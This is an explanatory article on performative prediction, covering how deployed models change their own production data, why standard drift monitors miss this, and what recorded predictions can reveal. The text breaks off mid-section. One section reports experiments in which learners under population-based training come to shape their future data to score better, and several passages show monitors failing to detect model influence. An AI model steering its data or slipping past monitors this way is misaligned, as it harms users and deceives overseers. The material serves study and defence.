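# Detecting when a deployed model has made production data resemble its training data

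## How a deployed model changes its own data

A machine-learning model learns from past records. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default, for example, fits a model to its old loans, with each borrower's income, debts and repayments. Those records are the training data, and the probability distribution behind them is the training distribution. Once the bank uses the model on new applicants, the applications it receives and the outcomes it later records are the production data, and the distribution behind them is the production distribution. The two distributions may differ, and the difference can grow or shrink over time. Convergence is a decrease in this difference.

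Drift is any change over time in the distribution that generates the data. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, write it as P(Xᵢ₋₁, Yᵢ₋₁) ≠ P(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), where X is the features of a case, such as income, Y is its outcome or label, and i is the time step. The formula does not include the cause of the change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of methods that monitor a model's performance for signs of change, likewise counts a shift in the incoming data, or in the relation between features and label, as drift regardless of cause.

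Textbook machine learning theory assumes a fixed data distribution that predictions cannot change. This is reasonable for weather, since forecasting rain does not cause it, but often fails for predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the objection to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast causes economic activity and so changes the outcome. He thought that economic theory and statistics alone therefore could not produce sound forecasts.

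In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under certain conditions a published prediction can come true even if people react to it. Let y = R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal at some point where R(ŷ) = ŷ. A forecast of that value comes true, although publishing it has changed the circumstances it describes. Accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a prediction had no effect on what it predicted.

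### Three routes from prediction to data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of feedback by the part of the process that a decision affects. These five kinds change the data in three ways.

A prediction about someone can change that person's outcome, an effect called outcome performativity. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a high probability of default, and the bank therefore grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant is more likely to default than at the ordinary rate. As Pagan and colleagues point out, this creates a feedback loop only if the bank uses the recorded outcome to retrain or test the model.

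A prediction can also change who or what appears in the data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes two ways this can happen when a news service selects stories by predicting its readers' tastes. Inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes the mix of users (covariate shift, a change in P(x)). Seeing a story may also change what a given reader wants to see next (concept shift, a change in P(y|x)). In fraud detection, fraudsters alter their methods to get past the detector, so the patterns it learned become rare.

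Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that began with 1,000 users, 496 in one group and 504 in a second group whose members were on average less interested in the recommended item. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 users. Because the simulation assumes this behaviour, it shows what the mechanism can do but not how often it operates. A real case would be hard to spot. For example, if non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them, it receives data only from the native speakers who stay.

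It is less clear how much recommendations make people's behaviour more uniform. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users and found that training on behaviour influenced by earlier recommendations made users more alike, with no matching gain in utility. But in some settings tested in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), feedback produced no more uniformity than random recommendations did, and sometimes less.

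The last way a model can change its own data is that its predictions can affect which outcomes anyone observes. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and an employer learns about the skills of only the people it hired. A bank that retrains on its own loan book fits the next model to people whom an earlier model approved, so the dataset can change even if the world does not. This loop does not exist if cases enter the dataset regardless of the decision.

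A lending model can change its own data in three ways at once. The interest rates it sets affect repayment, its refusals discourage later applications, and only the loans it grants produce a repayment history.

### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalized a deployed model's influence on its own data in 2020, calling it performative prediction. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where someone who says "I apologize" is performing an apology, not merely describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

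Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, z = (x, y) for a case with its features and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a penalty for the model's error on that case. The risk of the model on a distribution Q is its expected loss there:

Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ∼ Q.

Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest risk on one fixed Q. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed Q with a distribution map D, a function that assigns to each deployed model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from its use. The performative risk is then the model's risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

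PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Since θ appears twice, a model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make this visible by writing φ for the model now in use and splitting the risk of a new model θ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term falls when the new model fits current data better, which they call learning. The bracket falls when deployment changes the data in a way that lowers the model's error, which they call steering. An error rate measured in production gives only the sum of the two, not how much comes from each.

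The usual response to drift is to retrain. In the framework, each round fits a new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

If a round of retraining returns the model it started from, that model is performatively stable. Formally, θₛ is stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ. An organisation can check this using only cases collected under the deployed model, by fitting the best model to them and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

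A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the smallest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data it would itself produce. Its risk is therefore no greater than that of a stable model θₛ, so PR(θₒ) ≤ PR(θₛ). Current data generally cannot confirm that a model is optimal, because they don't show how people would respond to a different one.

An example from Kehrenberg and colleagues shows that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. The loss is z(θ² + 1), and deploying θ produces data z with mean √(a₁θ + a₀). On any fixed distribution with a positive mean, θ = 0 minimizes the expected loss, so it is stable. With a₀ = a₁ = 1, its performative risk is 1. Moving to θ = −0.2 raises the factor θ² + 1 to 1.04, which would increase the loss on fixed data, but deployment lowers the mean of z to about 0.89, so the performative risk falls to about 0.93. Retraining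 on the data that θ = −0.2 produces would return the model to θ = 0, which has a lower expected loss on that data.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining settles down. The loss must be strongly convex in θ, with curvature of at least γ, and its gradient may change by at most β per unit of change in the data. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, meaning that

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

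for every pair of models, where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, roughly the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining approaches a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. At ε = 0 the data do not respond to the model and the ordinary theory returns.

Sensitivity is the condition most likely to fail. It requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. A doctor who treats every patient above a fixed risk score violates it, because a tiny change in a score near the cutoff can determine whether the patient is treated. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the continuity assumption "provably false in many practical applications". Without continuity, a stable model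 may not exist. Even with it, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable when the model strongly influences the data.

Their solution is to let an institution draw at random from several models. For convex losses, there is always a mixture that is approximately stable, meaning that no single model beats it by more than a chosen margin, however small, on the pooled data its members produce. Their algorithm finds such a mixture in a number of deployments that grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Steady convergence of retraining to one self-consistent model is therefore a special case, though a useful one to reason with.

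### Drift with and without the model

Much drift is intrinsic, meaning that it would have occurred without the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's ageing patient population, and Krueger and colleagues mention a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. Performative drift is caused by the model's own predictions or by decisions based on them. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) distinguishes it from intrinsic drift by the causal relationship between the predictions and the drift. The two kinds can have the same size and shape. A system can undergo both at once, and Gower-Winter and colleagues note that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish them.

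The feedback that causes performative drift can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted event more likely, or self-defeating, making it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each from hospitals. A high predicted chance of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. When the patient then dies, the prediction looks right judged by the outcome alone, even though it may have harmed the patient. A high predicted chance of readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction looks wrong even though it helped the patient.

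For streams of data, Gower-Winter and colleagues instead define the direction of feedback by how the frequency of similar cases changes. If spammers reword their messages whenever a filter catches them, messages like the caught ones become rarer, so the feedback is self-defeating even though each caught message was spam. Pagan and colleagues warn that some writers use "positive" and "negative" feedback to mean amplifying and damping, while others mean desirable and undesirable.

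The direction of the effect may even differ between the people a company tests on and everyone else. In the worst case considered in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), the sample fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population defies them. A company that tests a routing app on selected drivers in San Francisco could then see its model's predictions confirmed there, only for the model to fail across the Bay Area.

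Several research communities use different names for these phenomena. *Feedback loop* is the general term for a system whose output returns as its input. Chaney and colleagues use *algorithmic confounding* for the distortion that arises when developers train or evaluate a recommender on behaviour that recommendations have already influenced. Krueger and colleagues use *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

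### The question

Suppose a bank finds that this year's applicants and repayments resemble its training data more closely than last year's did. A recession may have ended, making borrowers more like those of earlier years. Or the model may have caused the change by charging some people rates that led them to default, discouraging others from applying, and keeping the rest out of the repayment record by rejecting them. Outside changes and the model's effects can also offset each other. If a hospital's patients grow sicker while its model triggers more follow-up care, the readmission rate may hardly change.

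To separate these cases, we need to know what the data would have looked like if nobody had deployed the model. The distribution map does not provide this. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not consider the case without deployment, so it does not define the effect of deployment. The fact that production data now resemble the training data cannot by itself show whether the world changed on its own, the model changed it, or both.

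## Why shrinking drift can be a sign of influence

### A numerical example

Suppose a retailer's customers spend 10 euros a week on average. The retailer starts to predict average spending and advertises more when the prediction is higher, so a prediction of p raises the average to 10 + 0.5p. Its model predicts the last average it observed. The first model is trained on an average of 10 and predicts 10, and customers then spend 15. If the retailer retrains every week, the figures change as follows.

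| Week | Average in the training data | Average in production | Gap | Spending due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 | 9.375 |

After t weeks the production average is 20 − 10(½)ᵗ and the gap is 10(½)ᵗ. The average approaches 20, where the model is performatively stable because customers spend 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 when it predicts 20. The gap halves each week because the data move half as much as the prediction does. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, ε is 0.5, and β equals γ for squared error, so each round multiplies the remaining distance to 20 by εβ/γ = 0.5.

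As the gap shrinks to zero, the model's effect on spending grows to 10 euros, half of what customers spend. Someone who compares production data with the latest training set would therefore see the least drift when the model's influence is greatest.

Whether drift appears to shrink depends on the reference data. The production average moves further from the original average of 10, with the distance growing from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* reports the same kind of growth in simulations with credit data. With a fixed model, the distance from the original data rose from 0.107 after one round of performative drift to 1.067 after ten. With a model retrained every round, it reached 1.255. An organisation that retrains often and discards its old data cannot measure this change.

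The size of the gap also does not show whether predictions raise or lower spending. If the prediction lowered spending to 10 − 0.5p, the production averages would be 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and the gaps would again be 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Influence does not always shrink the gap. If each prediction raised the average to 10 + p, spending would grow by 10 euros every week and the gap would stay at 10.

### Why distributions alone cannot name the cause

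Imagine a second retailer whose predictions affect nothing. Its customers' average spending goes from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 because they are recovering from a recession. This retailer also retrains every week, so it has the same training sets, predictions and gaps as the first. Someone who has only the sequence of distributions can't tell the two retailers apart.

This limits every statistical test. Take "the model has no influence" as the null hypothesis, and let α be the test's false-alarm rate, meaning the highest probability of rejecting the null in any world where it is true. If the null allows arbitrary intrinsic drift, then for every influenced world Q it contains an uninfluenced world P that produces the same data. The test must behave identically in both, so

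Pr(reject in Q) = Pr(reject in P) ≤ α.

The test's power is therefore no greater than its false-alarm rate. A procedure that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time does as well as any test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the equation holds at every sample size.

A sampling error that carries over into the next week's data does not prove that the model had an influence if intrinsic drift can be arbitrary. If one week's sample happens to average 15.2 instead of 15, the first retailer's model predicts 15.2, and the next average is 17.6 instead of 17.5. The model could have caused this change, but so could customers or competitors who read last week's published average and reacted to it. Arbitrary intrinsic drift includes such reactions because they don't require a model.

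Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, call a problem untestable if no test has more power against any alternative than its false-alarm rate. They prove that conditional independence (whether X and Y are unrelated once Z is taken into account) is untestable when Z is continuous. In the retailers' case, no test has power because the null contains an exact duplicate of the influenced world. The conditional independence result is more surprising, because no valid test has power even against some dependent distributions that differ clearly from every independent one. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes a null case as a blind spot when it "looks the same" to the test as a real dependence.

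Shah and Peters conclude that a useful test has to restrict the null with knowledge from outside the data. For the first retailer, this would mean limiting how spending could have changed without the model. If the retailer knows that average spending never moves by more than 1 euro a week on its own, it can conclude that something else contributed to the jump from 10 to 15 euros. The assumption helps only if the retailer was already tracking spending in the early weeks, because from week 4 on, every change is 0.625 euros or less, which ordinary drift could explain.

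The other ways out require different data:

- The retailer can record which prediction it made for each customer and compare outcomes within the same week. This needs care, because predictions normally depend on features that affect the outcome anyway. As Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out, a difference in outcomes between cases with different predictions may show only that the predictor separates them well. Adjusting for the features leads back to conditional independence, and so to the theorem of Shah and Peters if a feature is continuous.
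- It can assign predictions at random, which breaks their link with the features. Suppose each customer's spending responds to the prediction made for that customer. If a random half gets a prediction of 10 and the rest get 20, their averages will be 15 and 20. At the second retailer the two halves would spend the same, whatever the economy did that week.
- It can keep some customers free of the model's influence. At the first retailer they would go on spending 10 euros, while at the second their spending would rise with everyone else's.

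### What common monitors compute

Standard drift monitors use none of this extra information. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on drift detection is about whether a change occurred, and that an alarm is implicitly a signal to retrain. For the first retailer, retraining raises spending from 15 to 20.

Many monitors compare a sample of training data with a sample of production data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between their cumulative distribution functions,

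KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of each sample at or below x. It works on one variable at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many variables at once. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, and checks whether cases are more similar within each dataset than across the two:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

with x and x′ drawn from one dataset and y and y′ from the other. For suitable kernels it is zero only if the distributions are equal. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, divides a variable into bins and adds up

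PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two datasets in bin i. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

Suppose individual spending at the first retailer follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 euros. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between training and production data is then about 0.38 in the first week, 0.20 in the second and 0.10 in the third. With fine bins, the population stability index over the same weeks is about 1, 0.25 and 0.06. By the third week the usual rule would class spending as stable, although the model accounts for almost half of it. A larger sample lets a test detect a smaller gap, but because the gap halves every week, detecting it for one more week takes about four times as many customers.

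Other monitors follow the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, tracks the error rate pₜ over the first t cases and its standard error sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It keeps the values p_min and s_min from the point where the sum pₜ + sₜ was lowest, and it signals drift when

pₜ + sₜ ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

A lower threshold, with 2 in place of 3, triggers a warning. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* explains that, with detectors of this family, a system can store the cases that arrive after a warning and retrain on them once the detector confirms drift.

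Such monitors react only when errors increase. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) calls drift detection "one-sided" for this reason, and notes that the result also depends on which model's errors one tracks. At the first retailer, an error-based monitor would raise no alert, because the mean squared error for individual customers falls from 50 in the first week to 31.25 and then 26.6, approaching the 25 that comes from ordinary differences between customers.

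ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits it into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. When it finds one, it signals a change and drops the older part. Because it responds to both rises and falls, it can detect feedback that DDM misses, but only while the average is still changing.

When outcomes arrive late, as loan defaults do, teams often cannot monitor errors in time. They may instead track the features or predictions, assuming that drift in them indicates a possible loss of performance (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). This approach can fail under outcome performativity, because a borrower's outcome can change while the application form stays the same.

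More detailed diagnosis helps find which part of the process changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same shift in a model's inputs can come from a new population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, and that separating the two generally improves estimates of the model's current performance. In the simulations of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), drifts with different causal origins left different patterns. For example, a change in how the outcome depends on the features could lower accuracy while the features stayed the same. This pattern does not show whether a model or an outside event changed the relation.

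### ADWIN and DDM on simulated feedback

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested how standard detectors respond to performative drift. They generated streams of 100,000 cases with one feature, x, between −1 and 1, and two classes. They drew each case from one of 200 small clusters, with probability proportional to the cluster's weight. Whenever the classifier gave a case the prediction that triggers feedback for its class, the weight of the case's cluster rose by a fixed amount σ, making similar cases more common. The feedback was therefore self-fulfilling, and σ set its strength.

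The researchers paired ADWIN and DDM with two simple classifiers. One predicted a class at random. The other predicted class 1 when x was above zero and class 0 otherwise, so similar cases kept getting the same prediction and feedback could build up around them.

With the threshold classifier, ADWIN detected the drift reliably at every strength except the weakest, σ = 0.0001. It did better there than the paper's checkerboard detector, which assigns predictions in a fixed alternating pattern. With the random classifier, neither ADWIN nor DDM detected drift reliably, because random predictions did not shift the stream in any consistent direction. ADWIN's performance therefore depended on which classifier was running.

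DDM detected no performative drift in any of the settings. In these streams, feedback can make the cases a classifier gets right more common, which lowers its error rate. If a classifier is wrong on half the stream and the cases it gets right then double in weight, its error rate falls to a third. DDM signals drift only when the error rate rises, so it misses this kind of drift.

ADWIN cannot tell performative from intrinsic drift, and it can detect drift only while it is under way. The threshold classifier eventually saturated the stream, after which the distribution stayed constant, and Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that one must detect performative drift before this happens. These results all come from simulated streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, and they could not say which values of σ correspond to real systems.

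### When errors concentrate at zero

At the first retailer, only the error in the average disappears. Customers still differ, so a prediction of the average remains wrong for most of them. Individual errors can also shrink if predictions enter the data as outcomes. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates house prices and later learns from sales that followed its estimates.

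They study the residuals, the differences between recorded outcomes and predictions. Let fₜ be the probability density of the residuals after t steps. Their main theorem assumes that there are an integrable function g and non-negative numbers ψₜ such that, for every x and t,

fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜ |g(ψₜx)|.

(For outcomes with n components, the first ψₜ becomes ψₜⁿ.) The right-hand side is an envelope over the density. Doubling ψₜ makes the envelope twice as high and half as wide. If ψₜ grows without limit, the residuals concentrate at zero, and their distribution approaches a Dirac delta. If ψₜ falls to zero, the residuals spread out, and the probability of finding one in any fixed interval goes to zero. Veprikov and colleagues call this limit the zero distribution and identify it with error amplification.

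Under the envelope, the probability that a residual is further than κ from zero is at most the integral of |g| over all points further than κψₜ from zero. As ψₜ grows, this region moves out to infinity and the integral goes to zero. By a related lemma, the variance of the residuals then falls at least as fast as 1/ψₜ².

The condition does not require feedback. A measuring device that its makers improve every year could satisfy it, as could a market that becomes more predictable for reasons unrelated to the model. Veprikov and colleagues interpret concentration at zero as a positive feedback loop, which is reasonable in their experiments because they fed the predictions back themselves. When the origin of the data is unknown, the same concentration could come from genuine improvement.

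For those experiments they generated 2,000 cases with ten features each, once with a linear relation to the outcome and once with a nonlinear one, and fitted linear regression models. At each step, with probability p (the "usage"), they replaced one outcome with the model's prediction plus random noise. They refitted the model at regular intervals. A second parameter, s (the "adherence"), set the size of the noise relative to the model's error, so a small s meant that users followed the predictions closely.

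When every new outcome was an exact copy of the prediction (p = 1, s = 0), the residuals concentrated at zero. When every prediction was used but followed very loosely (p = 1, s = 3), they spread out towards the zero distribution. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, their distribution hardly changed. Across a grid of settings, errors shrank or grew under almost every combination.

Feedback in the same system can make errors shrink, grow or stay the same, depending on how people use the predictions. The experiments confirm that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but only for synthetic data and linear models. They don't estimate how often real systems fall into each case.

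### Retraining on the model's own labels

Model outputs can also become training labels. Someone might use an image tagger to label photos before posting them online, and the tagger's developers might later collect the labelled photos to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analyses when this feedback amplifies a bias and when the bias stays bounded.

The simplest case is a set of pictures of female health workers in which nothing visible distinguishes doctors from nurses. Two thirds of the labels say "nurse". The classifier with the fewest expected errors will label every new picture "nurse", since that is always the more likely label. If adding these newly labeled pictures doubles the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. The gap between the model's output and its training data then shrinks from 33 percentage points to 17, because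 the model's own labels have changed the data while its output has stayed at 100% nurses.

A model that instead labels a random two thirds of new pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes on individual pictures but leaves the share of "nurse" labels at 67%. Someone who monitored that share would find no drift, even if the model had produced most of the new labels.

Taori and Hashimoto call a learning algorithm uniformly faithful with error δ if, on average, the bias of the models it produces differs from the bias of their training data by at most δ. The condition has to hold for every way of labelling the given inputs. In each round of their process, people add m new labelled examples, the current model adds k, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. The bias of the model then never moves further from the bias of the human labels than

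((m + k)/m) δ.

The bound comes from the point at which the dataset's bias stops changing. Let b be the excess bias of the dataset. The model adds at most δ to it, so the examples it labels have an excess of at most b + δ, while the human examples have none. At the balance point b = (k/(m + k))(b + δ), which gives b = (k/m)δ. The model's excess is then b + δ, which equals the bound. If the model labels 80% of new examples, the bound is 5δ, and at 50% it is 2δ. If people stop adding labels, m is zero and there is no bound.

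The theorem also requires that δ not grow with the dataset. It assumes that the inputs and the way people label them never change, which excludes intrinsic drift. Taori and Hashimoto list this assumption as a limitation, since new products and events change what people photograph and write about.

They tested the theory on three tasks. For the first, they used synthetic images, half of them showing dogs, and measured the share that the classifier predicted were dogs. Over 90 rounds of feedback, this share rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an increasing bias.

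In the second task, a model labelled activities and the people performing them. For activities that mostly showed women, about 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Because this initial error was 20 points, the bound quickly passed 100% and no longer limited the bias. The bias grew rapidly, and after 16 rounds the female share of predictions was 97% when the model labelled 80% of new images and 95% when it labelled half. For activities that mostly showed men, predictions became more male.

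In the third task, a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences and wrote 80% of new examples. The researchers compared two ways of choosing its words. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the more probable words, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. With nucleus sampling, the share of toxic completions began and ended at 14.5%. With beam search, it fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The original text was 23% toxic, so the feedback pushed toxicity further below the human level.

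Repetition changed more. Taori and Hashimoto measured it by counting quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search figure exceeded the theoretical bound, which does not apply to methods that fail to reproduce the variety of their training data.

As a remedy, they trained the beam-search model for five times as long, until it fitted its training set very closely. This reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but it also made the text less coherent and raised the share of memorised passages from 11% to 25%. They also suggest marking generated text with hidden signals, called watermarks, so that developers could exclude it from later training.

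A dataset can look stable even when most of its new labels come from the model, because a bounded bias means that the model changes the measured statistic only slightly. The bound also applies only to that statistic. With nucleus sampling, for example, toxicity stayed level while repetition slowly increased.

### Testing whether a learner exploits its influence

In the cases so far, the model changes its data as a side effect. A learning algorithm might also come to favour predictions because they make later data easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built small artificial tasks, which they call unit tests, to check whether an algorithm does this.

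In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but reduces the expected squared error on the first number at the next step by σ², its usual variance. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts this extra error to make its future data easier to predict.

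The second test uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses actions and receives rewards. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learner to count only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. Frequent cooperation means it is responding to an incentive to shape its own future.

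Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, and they failed more often when replacements were more frequent. The loss and the rewards had not changed, but learners that happened to make their own future easier scored better later, and the selection step copied them.

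Follow-up experiments in the same paper separated two explanations. In one experiment, a different outer training procedure also led to failure, but only when it rewarded results over more than one step, which supports the idea that a longer time horizon exposes the incentive. In the other, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any outer procedure, and cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in those runs. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to receive high rewards when it cooperates and may overrate cooperation.

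Context swapping, a remedy tested in the same paper, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This brought failures in both tests close to the ordinary level, but with ten learners and a replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

A unit test examines an algorithm under conditions that the researchers control, so it cannot show whether a model has influenced a particular production dataset. An algorithm that passes may also still be harmful because, as Krueger and colleagues note, a learner with no incentive to change its data may still change them incidentally. For example, the retailer's model only repeats the last average it observed, but it still doubles what customers spend.

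To see whether failing the tests mattered in a richer setting, the researchers simulated a news recommender in which each recommendation changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed the audience faster and shifted readers' interests further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the effect. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

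## What recorded predictions can show without an experiment

An organisation that records each person's features, prediction and outcome can compare people who received different predictions in the same period. But it still has to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the features.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such records are enough. Their target is the average outcome of people with features x if someone set their prediction to p:

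M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = p)].

Here Ŷ is the prediction, and "do" marks an intervention. Without "do", the formula would describe only the people who happened to receive p. The difference M(x, p) − M(x, p′) is the effect of giving someone p instead of p′. It gives the effect of having a model at all only if one of the two predictions is equivalent to no prediction, like a "low risk" label that nobody acts on.

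The analysis assumes that predictions change outcomes but not who appears in the data, and that the model affects a person only through that person's own prediction. These assumptions hold when a borrower's interest rate depends on their risk score, but fail when people stop applying because they expect a refusal.

### When the prediction is a function of the features

Suppose a bank's model predicts the loss on a loan from the borrower's debt x, and the prediction affects the actual loss y through the interest rate:

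p = 2x

y = 2x + 0.5p = 3x.

The records fit y = 3x, in which the prediction has no effect, and y = 1.5p, in which only the prediction matters, just as well as they fit the true equation. Every borrower with the same debt received the same prediction, so the bank never observes what happens when p changes and x does not, no matter how many borrowers it records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M is unidentifiable in this way for any deterministic model whose predictions affect outcomes, unless the analyst can assume more about the form of the relation.

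A regression will still return an answer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran simulations using features from a US Census Bureau survey of 195,665 Californians. They fitted a linear model to real incomes, then generated new incomes as βᵀX + αŶ plus random noise, where βᵀX is a weighted sum of the features and α is the strength of the influence of the prediction Ŷ. They then trained a second linear model to predict the new incomes from both the features and the recorded predictions, a method they call predicting from predictions.

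Because the recorded predictions were almost exactly βᵀX, the second model learned (1 + α)Ŷ, so its coefficient on the prediction was 1 + α when the true influence was α. If the predictions had no effect, the coefficient would still be 1, and an analyst who took it as a measure of influence would wrongly conclude that they had one.

The error became visible when the researchers replaced the deployed model with one trained on shuffled incomes. If the new prediction is p′, the true average is βᵀX + αp′, but the second model gives (1 + α)p′, which is off by p′ − βᵀX however weak the influence. A regression that ignores the predictions gives (1 + α)βᵀX and is off by α times that distance, so its error is smaller when α is below 1.

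### Comparing one deployment with the next

A model update gives people with the same features different predictions before and after the change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' Proposition 1 states how much this matters to someone who ignores the influence. Suppose the outcome is some function of x plus αŶ, and an analyst learns to predict it from x alone while model f is in use. When model f′ replaces f, the analyst's expected loss rises by an amount Δ with

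(μ/2) α²d² ≤ Δ ≤ (γ/2) α²d², where d² = E[(f(X) − f′(X))²].

The constants μ and γ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss function. For squared error, both equal 2, so Δ is exactly α²d². If α is 0.5 and the two models' predictions differ by 4 for everyone, the mean squared error rises by 0.25 × 16 = 4.

An analyst who knows d could try to solve this equation for α. But the proposition assumes that nothing else changed between the two deployments, and a recession in the same month could raise the error just as much. To rule that out, the analyst would again need outside knowledge of intrinsic drift.

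The contrast between deployments also shrinks as successive models become more alike. At the retailer in the previous section, d halves every week, so the extra error falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. Once the model is performatively stable, d and Δ are both zero, even if α is large. The analyst can still compare similar people who received different predictions within one deployment.

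### Three sources of variation

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which records from a single deployment are enough.

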